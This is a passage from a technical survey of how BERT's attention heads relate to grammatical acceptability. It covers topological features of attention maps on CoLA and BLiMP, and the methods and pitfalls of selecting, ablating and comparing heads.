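When BERT is frozen, a linear classifier on the [CLS] vector is barely better than chance, but a classifier using graph features of the same model's attention maps reaches an MCC of 0.42, even on unfamiliar sources. Pre-training must therefore have given BERT information about acceptability that isn't easy to read from [CLS]. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the graph features come from all twelve layers and the [CLS] vector comes only from the top one.

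For the fine-tuned model, the gain is 0.145 in domain but only 0.029 out of domain. When Cherniavskii and colleagues compressed the many graph features into 100 combined ones, the in-domain score fell from 0.725 to 0.632, but the out-of-domain score fell only from 0.565 to 0.558. Much of the in-domain advantage evidently came from fine details that don't carry over to sentences from other publications.

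The gain also depends on how well the researchers fine-tuned BERT. Proskurina and colleagues reached 0.634 in domain with BERT alone, about the same as H0M in the table above. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, varied the amount of fine-tuning directly. They turned each head's graph into small images that record when components and cycles appear and disappear as the threshold changes, then trained a neural network on these images. The table below gives their MCC on the whole development set when they averaged the two weights between each pair of tokens.

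| Passes through the training data | BERT | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.586 |
| 20 | 0.591 | 0.595 |

After 20 passes the lead has almost vanished. With the larger of the two weights instead of the average, the two scores are equal.

Much simpler features do nearly as well. *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya, 2022) used only the numbers of components and cycles at six thresholds. These features scored 0.549 on the development set, against 0.559 for BERT. On CoLA's test set, whose labels are hidden from researchers, they scored 0.508, against 0.492 for BERT. A single well-chosen head scored 0.427 on the development set and 0.385 on the test set.

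Perez and Reinauer also needed few heads. In the model with four passes of fine-tuning, two heads scored 0.560, slightly more than all 144 together. The most useful heads were mostly in the later layers and largely attended to [SEP]. If attention to [SEP] has little effect, as Clark and colleagues suspect, these graphs may partly measure how often a head had no words to connect. That could help predict acceptability even if the graphs don't trace any grammatical relation.

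Results in other languages vary with the kind of error. In Italian, where the data come from linguistics publications as in CoLA, the full set of features raised the fine-tuned model's score from 0.351 to 0.597 on the development set and from 0.382 to 0.424 on the test set. The Swedish data consist of learners' sentences with wrongly formed or wrongly chosen words. The features scored 0.442 on the Swedish development set and 0.478 on the test set, slightly below BERT alone (0.462 and 0.500). H0M alone did better than BERT on the Swedish development set (0.542) but much worse on the test set (0.375). Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest that the features may miss errors in word formation and word choice. A misspelling like *kesy* is closer to these errors than to most of those in CoLA.

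### Choosing heads for minimal pairs

Cherniavskii and colleagues also tested frozen BERT on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs on which guessing would be right half the time. This task needs no trained classifier. For a given head, they calculated H0M for both sentences in a pair and picked as acceptable the one with the lower value, which means stronger links.

A second measure, representation topology divergence, compares the two graphs token by token. It lowers the threshold step by step and adds up how long groups of tokens stay separate in one graph after joining in the other. In one example, a head links *murmured* to the rest of the unacceptable sentence *Cheryl had murmured Tara* at a weight of 0.53. It links *trained* to the rest of *Cheryl had trained Tara* at only 0.35, so this link adds the difference, 0.18, to the divergence.

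| Method | All pairs | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of all 144 heads, H0M | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| Best single head, H0M | 75.4% | 82.1% |
| Best head for each phenomenon, H0M | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Chosen group of heads, H0M | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| Chosen group of heads, divergence | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| BERT's word probabilities | 84.2% | 92.4% |
| Human participants | 88.6% | 90.9% |

The large differences between the first five rows come mainly from the choice of heads, which required labelled pairs. Cherniavskii and colleagues generated up to 100 extra pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 types, tried every head on them, and built groups by adding two heads at a time as long as accuracy improved. The extra pairs don't overlap with the benchmark but come from the same templates, so the benchmark tested the selected heads on new sentences but not on new constructions.

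The published selection procedure also picks one of two scoring rules for each head. If the second rule is the reverse of the first, the labels also determine whether stronger or weaker links count as a sign of acceptability.

The figures for the graph methods are also the highest of five runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. BERT's word probabilities need no labelled pairs, yet they are only 1.6 points behind the best group overall and 3.5 points ahead on agreement. The vote of all heads, at 64.8%, is the fairest measure of what the heads contain without the help of labelled pairs.

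Selecting the heads doesn't take many labels, though. Groups of BERT heads selected with a single labelled pair per phenomenon still classified about 80% of agreement pairs correctly on average. Selection from so little data seems unlikely to produce this result if the heads held no information about agreement.

The best single head, both overall and for agreement, is labeled 8-0, which would be 9-1 in Clark and colleagues' numbering. Their best head for linking subjects with verbs was 8-2. If both studies used the same release of BERT, then the head that best links subjects with verbs is different from the head whose attention maps best separate *is* from *are* by their overall shape.

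Neither measure suits misspellings. The divergence requires both sentences to have the same number of tokens, and Cherniavskii and colleagues cut the longer sentence when the numbers differ. With *kesy* split into *ke* and *##sy*, every later token would be compared with the wrong token. H0M also depends on the number of tokens. If a head spreads its weight evenly, H0M is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.909 for the eleven tokens of the correct sentence and 0.917 for the twelve of the misspelled one. The method would then reject the misspelled sentence only because it has an extra token.

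### What acceptability training changes

Proskurina and colleagues compared BERT's attention maps before and after fine-tuning on acceptability, in English and in Russian. They measured the change in the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and the change in the graph features with a correlation-based distance. In English BERT, the features changed most clearly in the last four layers. In Russian BERT, the change grew steadily from the bottom layer to the top. Some changes in the lower layers showed up in the graph features but not in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example when small weights crossed a low threshold while the large weights stayed the same.

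The concentration in the top layers also appears on tasks other than acceptability. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that fine-tuning changed the last two layers most on all but one of the language tasks it covers.

Part of the reason may be which tokens the classifier uses. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) describes two ways of training RoBERTa on CoLA. When the classifier used only the first token, attention in the last three layers became much more spread out. When it used the average of all tokens, attention changed little. A classifier that uses only the first token requires the model to gather all the relevant information there, and the top layers seem to adapt to that. Attention maps may therefore change after training on CoLA without a change in how BERT handles grammar. This fits Htut and colleagues'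 finding that training on CoLA hardly affected which grammatical relations the heads follow.

Proskurina and colleagues used the weights their linear classifier gave to each head's features to find out which heads help to judge sentences. In English, the most useful heads overall were mostly in the last two layers. In both languages, heads in the middle layers contributed more for errors of syntax and morphology (the form of words). The middle layers also worked best for locating errors in Yin and colleagues' untrained test. But the weights show only which features helped this classifier, and because many features overlap, it could have relied on others instead.

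### Flatter attention in unacceptable sentences

Proskurina and colleagues found that, in both languages, the graphs of unacceptable sentences had more components than those of acceptable sentences at the lowest and highest thresholds. This indicates that attention weights differ less from one another in unacceptable sentences. In acceptable sentences, the heads tended to put most of their weight on one token, usually the main verb.

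If this applied to the running example, *are* would attract more weight in the correct sentence than *is* does in the faulty one. A head that points to errors would do the opposite. This pattern agrees with the rule that worked on BLiMP, which counts the sentence with stronger links as acceptable. However, the comparison is between collections of different sentences, so the two groups may also differ in length, vocabulary or construction.

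In Russian, Proskurina and colleagues also found that distances to fixed patterns helped with word-level errors, including spelling, punctuation and agreement errors. For more complicated errors, the component and cycle counts and related features were equally useful.

This is the most direct evidence that the shape of a BERT model's attention responds to misspellings, but it is weak. The study has no control like Tsuji and colleagues' split dataset to separate the effect of the spelling from that of the extra tokens. In one of its published examples, a recipe title with several misspelled words, the most important feature was a count of cycles in head 9-5, not a pattern distance.

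The next table gives the share of sentences each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over the in-domain and out-of-domain sets. The graph classifiers used two additional features that Proskurina and colleagues introduced. One is the largest number of edges that can be chosen without any two sharing a token, and the other is whether every cycle of more than three tokens has an edge between two tokens that aren't adjacent in the cycle.

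| Sentences | English BERT | English graph features | Russian BERT | Russian graph features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 94.3% | 84.5% | 92.1% | 80.6% |
| Syntax errors | 55.6% | 73.0% | 55.7% | 76.6% |
| Morphology errors | 69.4% | 82.5% | 20.0% | 53.9% |
| Errors of meaning | 63.0% | 76.3% | 25.0% | 46.6% |

The graph classifiers catch more errors of every kind, but they also reject far more acceptable sentences. In a typical set of 100 English sentences, about 70 of which are acceptable, BERT would wrongly reject four and the graph classifier eleven. Some of the improvement on errors may come from rejecting more sentences overall, which BERT could also do with a lower threshold for rejection. Both Russian classifiers often failed on long sentences with agreement errors between distant words, the type of error in *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*.

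The MCC takes both kinds of mistake into account, and it gives a less favourable picture for English:

| Classifier | In domain | Out of domain | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Graph features from BERT | 0.726 | 0.556 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.692 | 0.637 | 0.608 |
| Graph features from RoBERTa-large | 0.695 | 0.604 | 0.616 |

The features have a clear advantage only for BERT on the in-domain set. Proskurina and colleagues chose the classifier's settings to maximise its score on that set, so the 0.726 is partly a result of that choice. On the hidden test, which nobody can tune for in this way, the features from BERT do worse than BERT itself. On the hidden test for Russian, there is no consistent difference. The features scored 0.39 against 0.37 on sentences from linguistic sources and 0.42 against 0.44 on machine-generated ones.

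### A comparison with simpler statistics

All these studies compared graph features with BERT, but they left open whether the topology contributes anything, since any reasonable summary of the 144 attention maps might do as well. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, November 2026) tested this using a BERT-base model fine-tuned with one pass through CoLA.

AlMarri's topological summary describes the edge lengths of each head's spanning tree with ten numbers, such as their mean, sum and spread. The simpler alternative uses four numbers per head:

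- how evenly the weights in a row are spread, on average
- the average weight that a token puts on itself
- the average of the largest weight in each row
- the average difference between the two weights of a pair of tokens

AlMarri removed duplicates and sentences with contradictory labels, then gave each set of numbers to the same type of linear classifier. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

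| Classifier | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning-tree summary | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
| Four simple statistics per head | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
| BERT | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |

The simple statistics scored higher than the topological summary on both sets, using fewer than half as many numbers. The out-of-domain difference of 0.070 is not quite statistically significant, since its interval (−0.140 to 0.001) includes zero. The evidence for the shortfall of 0.107 against BERT is stronger.

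Cherniavskii and colleagues' earlier out-of-domain gain of 0.029 is small next to the interval for BERT alone, which is about 0.16 wide, although a direct comparison on the same sentences would be more precise. BERT's MCC also varied widely by source, from 0.104 on one publication to 0.711 on another, which supplied 210 of the 497 out-of-domain sentences.

AlMarri also proved two properties of the summary. The first is that it reveals the length of the sentence. A spanning tree for *n* tokens has *n* − 1 edges, so dividing the sum *S* of the edge lengths by their mean gives the number of edges:

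$$n = 1 + \frac{S}{\bar{d}}$$

In the four-token example, dividing the sum, 1.4, by the mean, 0.467, gives three edges and therefore four tokens. A classifier given both features could therefore appear to judge grammar while relying on sentence length. This is unlikely to explain the scores here, because a classifier given only sentence length accepted every sentence and scored 0, and a linear classifier can't divide one feature by another. Other classifiers can, however, and Cherniavskii and colleagues found that sentence length influenced the predictions of their graph classifier.

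The second property is that the summary discards direction. AlMarri averages the two weights between each pair of tokens before building the tree, so shifting weight from one direction to the other changes nothing. Compare two heads on a three-token input:

| | Even head | | | Circling head | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **A** | **B** | **C** | **A** | **B** | **C** |
| A takes from | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
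| B takes from | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| C takes from | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

In the circling head, A draws mainly on B, B on C, and C on A. But the average for every pair is still 0.33, so both heads have the same tree and the same ten numbers. The fourth simple statistic distinguishes them because it measures the difference between the two directions. Using the larger weight, as Cherniavskii and colleagues did, would also distinguish these two heads, but not the circling head from one that circles the other way.

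It's uncertain whether the lost direction explains the lower score. Perez and Reinauer tried graphs that kept the direction and found no improvement on CoLA, though they suspected a technical problem with the scale of their images.

AlMarri tested a much narrower summary than the earlier studies did, so his result doesn't directly refute them. His summary leaves out cycles, distances to patterns and all directed features. He also used only one fine-tuned model and didn't tune the classifier. The scores for the two sets of attention features come from saved totals because the study's records don't include individual predictions.

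The result raises the question of whether topology is needed, which the earlier studies can't answer because they didn't compare their features with simple statistics. Some of their own evidence suggests it may not be. The most influential group of features in Cherniavskii and colleagues' classifier consisted of the number of edges, the number of components and the average number of edges per token, all from the last layer. The two edge features only count how many weights exceed a threshold, which requires no topology.

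### Information in the maps and BERT's use of it

Attention maps can contain information about acceptability that the model's verdict doesn't reflect, and the frozen model is the clearest example. A classifier using its attention maps reached an MCC of 0.42, while one using its [CLS] vector, from which the verdict is made, reached 0.04. Hardly any of the maps' information about acceptability was available in a simple form in that vector.

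Fine-tuning brings BERT and the graph classifier closer, but they still classify some sentences differently. In Proskurina and colleagues' English results, BERT wrongly rejected 5.7% of the acceptable sentences and the graph classifier 15.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 9.8% of those sentences. A classifier that explained how BERT classifies sentences should reproduce BERT's mistakes as well as its correct classifications, so a graph classifier that outperforms BERT is, to that extent, a poorer explanation of it.

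The maps hold some information about BERT's reliability. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (2023) uses graph features of the maps to estimate how likely a model's verdict is to be wrong, with tests on English, Italian and Russian acceptability data. The estimates were up to 16% better than those of standard methods, and features from the last layer were generally the most informative. However, a map could reflect the model's difficulty with a sentence without causing it.

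Such a connection could arise because attention weights are computed from the token vectors. If the vectors entering a layer already differ between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the layer's maps will probably differ too, whether or not anything later depends on the difference. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found that the vectors of 25 newer left-to-right models differ in this way. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. The method also worked on grammatical phenomena that were not used to calculate the averages. At the token just before the error, where the two sentences of a pair are still equally grammatical, it did about as well as with shuffled labels.

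To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene in its processing. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) did this with newer left-to-right models in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. After *The man knows who the teacher liked*, the sentence can end, but after *The man knows that the teacher liked*, an object such as *her* has to follow. Kumon and Yanaka copied the output of one head from one sentence into the model's processing of the other and measured how much the prediction changed. In Pythia 1B, a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect, and largely the same heads mattered in seven constructions. Amplifying the components they had identified made the models more accurate on acceptability benchmarks.

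The experiment copied the head's output, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so even this experiment doesn't show that the shape of the map matters. The graph studies of BERT select heads whose maps distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, but they don't alter those heads to see whether BERT's acceptability predictions change.

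## How researchers choose which heads to study

Most studies of BERT-base describe only a handful of its 144 heads. Researchers may choose the heads with the most striking maps, the best scores on a grammar test or the largest effect on the model's output, and these criteria often lead to different heads. A researcher's claims about a head are therefore limited by how they chose it.

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish |
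|---|---|---|
| Picking by eye | Attention maps of some sentences | A pattern exists in those sentences |
| Best score on a labelled task | Sentences with marked answers | A head's weights or output match the answers |
| Gradient-based importance | A task with labels, and one pass forward and back through the model per example | Roughly how sensitive the model's error is to each head |
| Switching off one head at a time | A task with labels, and one test run per head | What the model loses when only that head is missing |
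| Learned gates | Further training on the task | A small set of heads that is enough after that training |

### Picking by eye and scoring on a task

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted BERT-base's attention maps into five recurring patterns. Vertical stripes show attention to [CLS] or [SEP], diagonals show attention to neighbouring tokens, and some maps combine the two. Blocks appear when the input contains two texts and tokens attend within their own text. They called all other maps heterogeneous and considered these the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning.

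Researchers in one study labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort many more. Between 32% and 61% of the maps were heterogeneous (irregular), depending on the task. This is an upper limit on the share that could follow linguistic relations, because an irregular map may not follow any.

Maps are a good source of ideas, but a striking map of one sentence doesn't show how the head behaves in others. Scoring every head on a treebank, as Clark and colleagues did, solves that problem. However, reporting only the best head for each relation can hide cases where several heads handle the same relation. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) describes two heads that link adjectives to their nouns, one over distances of up to two positions and the other over longer ones, as between *stable* and *economy* in *a stable, green economy*. If subjects are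 split between heads in the same way, the best subject head's modest score understates how well BERT's heads identify subjects together.

Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, scored the heads' outputs instead of their attention weights. A head's output at [CLS] is a vector of 64 numbers. For each of ten tasks, they trained a simple classifier on each head's vector, ranked the heads by accuracy on validation data, and joined the vectors of the best twelve into one vector of 768 numbers, the same length as BERT's usual vector for a token. This table gives the test accuracy for the four tasks most closely related to agreement and errors.

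| What the classifier has to detect | BERT's last layer | BERT's best layer | Twelve best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the subject is plural | 82.0% | 84.7% | 88.2% |
| Two neighbouring words in the wrong order | 78.1% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| A noun or verb that doesn't belong | 59.6% | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | 65.5% | 65.9% | 74.6% |

The selected heads evidently contain information about faulty sentences that is harder to extract from any single layer's [CLS] vector. But Jo and Myaeng compared them with whole layers, not with twelve random heads, so some of the gain may come just from combining several layers. They also found that heads that scored high on syntax tended to score high on meaning. A head with a high score may therefore carry a lot of information of every kind rather than specialize in one.

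### Importance from gradients

A head can contain information that the model never uses. To measure each head's effect on the model's performance, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied its output by a number ξ. The head works normally when ξ is 1 and is off when ξ is 0. Its importance is the average sensitivity of the model's error to a small change in ξ:

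$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is on example *x*, Att is the head's output, and 𝔼 is an average over the examples. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so that opposite effects don't cancel. If strengthening a head raises the loss by 0.3 per unit of ξ on one sentence and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the average without the bars is zero, but the importance is 0.3.

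One forward and backward pass per example is enough to score all 144 heads. But the formula measures the slope at ξ = 1, while removing a head sets ξ to 0. If the loss stays flat until ξ nears 0 and only then rises, an important head will get a low score.

Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer, dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the layer's squared scores. If all twelve heads in one layer score 0.01 and all twelve in another score 0.1, all 24 end up at 0.29. A ranking of all 144 heads therefore depends partly on this rescaling.

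Newer methods modify the gradient score, mainly to make models smaller. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that a head focused on a few tokens and one that spreads its weight widely can get similar scores, so it adds a measure of that spread. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes the scores at each step because they go out of date as the model loses heads.

### Switching heads off

Ablation directly measures the effect of removing a head. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned uncased BERT-base, the version that ignores capital letters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then set the output of one head at a time to zero. For most heads, this made little difference to accuracy, and for some it improved accuracy.

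In another test, Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in a single layer and removed the other eleven. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.96 to +0.10 points, depending on the layer, and was never statistically significant. Removing heads throughout the model has a larger effect. Starting with the least important, they could remove about 40% of the heads without a noticeable loss, but accuracy fell sharply after that. For a BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, the limit was about 50%, or 72 heads.

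Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled a head by giving every token in the sentence the same weight, so the head still passed on an average of the value vectors but lost its learned pattern. On each of the seven tasks they tested, disabling certain heads improved fine-tuned BERT. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, another test of whether one text follows from another.

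RTE's development set has only 277 examples, so the 3.2-point gain amounts to nine more correct answers, and it is the best result from trying all twelve layers on the same data. The evidence that many heads are dispensable is stronger than the evidence that removing particular heads improves BERT.

Kovaleva and colleagues also used ablation to check heads they had picked by attention weights. In 473 short sentences, two heads stood out for connecting words with related roles in the situation described, such as *he* and *agitated* in *He was becoming agitated*. These heads may follow a real relation in language, but disabling either one did not reduce fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on any of the tasks.

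### Gates that learn to close

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to remove. They worked with translation models, not BERT. They multiplied each head's output by a gate *g* between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} P(g_h \neq 0)$$

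The number of open gates changes in jumps, so training can't adjust it gradually. Voita and colleagues therefore drew each gate's value at random from a distribution that training could adjust, and penalized the probability that the gate was open. A larger λ increases this penalty. By the end of training, nearly all gates were either fully open or fully closed.

Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, which process the source sentence, from an English–Russian translation model. Its score on BLEU, a translation metric with a maximum of 100, fell by only 0.15 points. Heads that attended to neighbouring words or followed syntactic relations were removed last. With 17 heads left, the model still had every function the researchers had identified. With fewer, some heads gained functions; for example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow syntactic relations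 as well. Because the model keeps training as heads are removed, the remaining heads may not do what they did in the original model.

Voita and colleagues traced each prediction back to the heads that contributed to it, which also led them to a type of head they had not been looking for. In each of their models, the most important head in the first layer put the most attention on the rarest words in the sentence. A head of this kind might respond to misspellings, although the tokenizer can split a misspelled word into common tokens.

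A more recent method by Nam and colleagues uses gates to separate helpful heads from harmful ones. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites its results as further evidence that a head's effect can depend on context.

### Which heads survive on CoLA

Little of this evidence concerns acceptability. Jo and Myaeng's fine-tuning tests covered paraphrases, sentence similarity and film reviews. Kovaleva and colleagues left out CoLA because people score only 66.4 on it. They attributed the low score to problems with how linguists collect judgements. Michel and colleagues included CoLA when they removed heads in order of importance, but not when they removed them one at a time.

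Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, give the most detailed results for CoLA. They fine-tuned BERT-base five times from the same pre-trained model, with different random starting values for the classifier. Each time, they removed the least important heads and feed-forward layers for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its score. They then compared the set of surviving parts with two sets of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the least important parts. They tested each set immediately, and again after resetting it to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuning it again.

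| Parts of BERT kept | MCC on CoLA, immediately | MCC after new fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | – |
| Survivors of one run | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Random parts | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Least important parts | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Only parts that survived all five runs | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Random parts, same size | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Least important parts, same size | 0.01 | 0.13 |

In the larger selections, even the least important parts reach 0.41 after new fine-tuning. Most of these selections contain over half of the model, so they have to include some of the survivors. The smaller selections show a much clearer difference, 0.49 against 0.15 and 0.13. Prasanna and colleagues found that on six of the nine tasks, the small selections performed almost equally well whichever parts they contained. CoLA is an exception, so certain parts of BERT seem to be especially useful for judging acceptability. However,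 the selections also include feed-forward layers, so the difference can't be attributed to the heads alone.

Which heads survived pruning depended heavily on the run. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32 for every task. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences determined which ones were pruned first.

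The surviving heads were also no more likely to be interpretable. The correlation between surviving all five runs and having a heterogeneous attention pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 when Prasanna and colleagues took into account the size of the vectors as well as the attention weights.

This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that specialized heads survive longest, but the two studies define an interpretable head differently. Voita and colleagues counted attention to the next or previous word as a specialized function, while Prasanna and colleagues put it in the diagonal class, not the heterogeneous one. Many of BERT's surviving heads had diagonal patterns. A head that follows direct objects but attends mostly to [SEP] when there is no object could also end up in the vertical class. The near-zero correlation is good evidence that irregular-looking maps don't identify the heads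 that survive, but weaker evidence that syntax heads are unimportant.

### The best of 144 guesses

Choosing the best head from many also creates a statistical problem. Suppose that all 144 heads guess at random which sentence in a minimal pair is acceptable. With 100 pairs, each head should get about 50 right, but its score will typically be off by about five points in either direction. The best of 144 independent guessers will be about 2.6 times that far above average:

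$$\text{expected best score} \approx 50\% + 2.6 \times \frac{50\%}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of pairs. Even if every head performs no better than chance, the best head should score about 63% on 100 pairs and about 54% on 1,000. On 100 pairs, the probability that at least one head reaches 60% is about 98%.

If researchers can also reverse a head's answers whenever that improves its score, as the selection procedure for BLiMP may allow, the best score expected by chance on 100 pairs rises to about 64%. Real heads resemble one another to some extent, so 144 of them behave like a smaller number of independent guessers, which lowers that figure. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how high the best score can get by chance for a particular set of heads.

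Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the head on one set of sentences and testing it on another. A guesser that scored 63% on the first set should fall to about 50% on the second. Michel and colleagues checked their single-head layers this way, choosing each layer's best head on 5,000 training examples and testing it on separate data. The results hardly changed, and in the layer with the largest difference, the loss grew from 0.14 to 0.26 points. Prasanna and colleagues used the same development set to find the important parts and to test them, so their score of 0.51 is probably somewhat too high.

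Testing the chosen heads on new sentences doesn't show whether they are special, since many other heads might do equally well. To find out, researchers need to compare them with random heads, as in the experiments on typo heads, where removing random heads sometimes did more damage. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) includes this control for a model of gene activity. The study ranked 324 heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes, then compared the effect of switching heads off with that of switching off matched random heads. A high rank did not mean that a head was important for the model's predictions.

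### Heads that cover for each other

Ablation can also miss heads that matter. Suppose two heads both carry the grammatical number of *keys* to the verb, and either one is enough for BERT to reject *is*. Removing one changes nothing because the other still works, so both appear useless unless researchers remove them together.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-documented case in GPT-2 small, which also has 144 heads. Given *Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to*, the model should continue with *Mary*. Three heads produce much of the model's preference for *Mary* over *John*, but removing all three lowers that preference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

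To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

*S* is the set of main heads, and *E* is the size of the change in the model's output when head *u* is also removed. The researchers compared methods by the probability that a backup head ranks above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.60, the best gradient-based method on the intact model scored 0.67, and the growth measure scored 0.94.

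They also tried removing other sets of three heads instead of the main ones. From 5,000 random sets, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in which layers they were in and how strongly removing them affected the model. Removing these sets gave an average score of only 0.40, so doing similar damage to the model isn't enough to reveal the backups. The method requires researchers to know the main heads already, and nobody has established which heads those are for BERT's judgements of agreement.

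Backups also occur outside this example. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several left-to-right models while the models processed ordinary text. Later parts of the models often made up for part of the loss, but how much varied greatly from token to token.

### Damage unrelated to a head's apparent role

Researchers make the opposite mistake when they see accuracy fall without a head and conclude that the model needed the pattern in the head's attention map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 2.0 to one entry of a vector in correct sentences and 2.2 in faulty ones. Only the difference of 0.2 reflects the error, but later layers were trained with a value of about 2. Setting the output to zero removes both the difference and the usual value, which may disrupt processing unrelated to errors. Replacing the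 output with its average, 2.1, would remove only the difference.

Removing a head's output also usually shortens the vector it was part of, so the next normalization scales up everything that remains. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda found this amplification on every token they examined when they set the output to zero, and on 91% of the tokens when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text. They estimate that normalization may account for around 30% of the apparent self-repair. Zeroing a head that supports the correct next word can even raise that word's score.

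BERT normalizes its vectors twice in every layer, so similar side effects could arise at many points. How a study disables a head therefore matters when comparing results. Michel and colleagues set the head's output to zero, while Kovaleva and colleagues made its attention weights equal, and the same head could look important in one test and unimportant in the other.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

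A label like 8-2 identifies a head only within one checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights). The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with all their matrices changes their labels but not the model's output. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random values to produce similar heads in the same position.

The published studies of BERT use both the cased version, which distinguishes capital letters, and the uncased version. Google trained these separately, so head 8-2 in one has no particular connection with head 8-2 in the other. A fine-tuned model keeps the head numbering of the checkpoint it started from, but Prasanna and colleagues found across five runs that a head that is important after one round of fine-tuning may be dispensable after another.

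Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well heads match across separately trained copies of GPT-like models. They trained 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each 12-layer one. For every head in one copy, they looked for the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention maps:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \; \text{sim}\left(A_i^{m}, A_j^{n}\right)$$

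*A* stands for a head's attention maps, *m* is the chosen copy and *n* runs over the other *N* − 1 copies. The similarity is a cosine averaged over 100 texts, with a maximum of 1. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even quite different maps can have a cosine well above zero, and 0.70 does not mean the heads are 70% the same.

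Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and heads matched less closely from one copy of the model to another on longer texts. The vectors that carry information from layer to layer were more stable than the heads, which may explain why the copies perform similarly. An optimizer setting that limits the growth of the weights made heads more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in performance.

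*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that attend to the previous token. In separately trained copies of Pythia models, these heads appeared at about the same point in training but in different positions. In the smallest model, they tended to develop in layer 3 or layer 4.

Both studies examined left-to-right models, but heads can be exchanged in the same way in BERT. The heads that Yin and colleagues found best at locating grammatical errors are also in the middle layers, so they may be among the hardest to find again in another copy. To look for a counterpart of head 8-2 in a different BERT, researchers have to repeat the subject–verb test on all 144 heads, then confirm the best-scoring head on new sentences. The MultiBERTs are a collection of separately trained copies of BERT, so researchers could run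 this check without training a new model.

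## How attention maps are drawn and what the drawings leave out

Researchers usually illustrate a chosen head with a picture of its attention weights for one sentence. The design of the picture can exaggerate or hide a pattern in the weights. Even an accurate picture leaves out the vectors that the head moves between tokens, so the head may move very little information between two tokens joined by a dark line.

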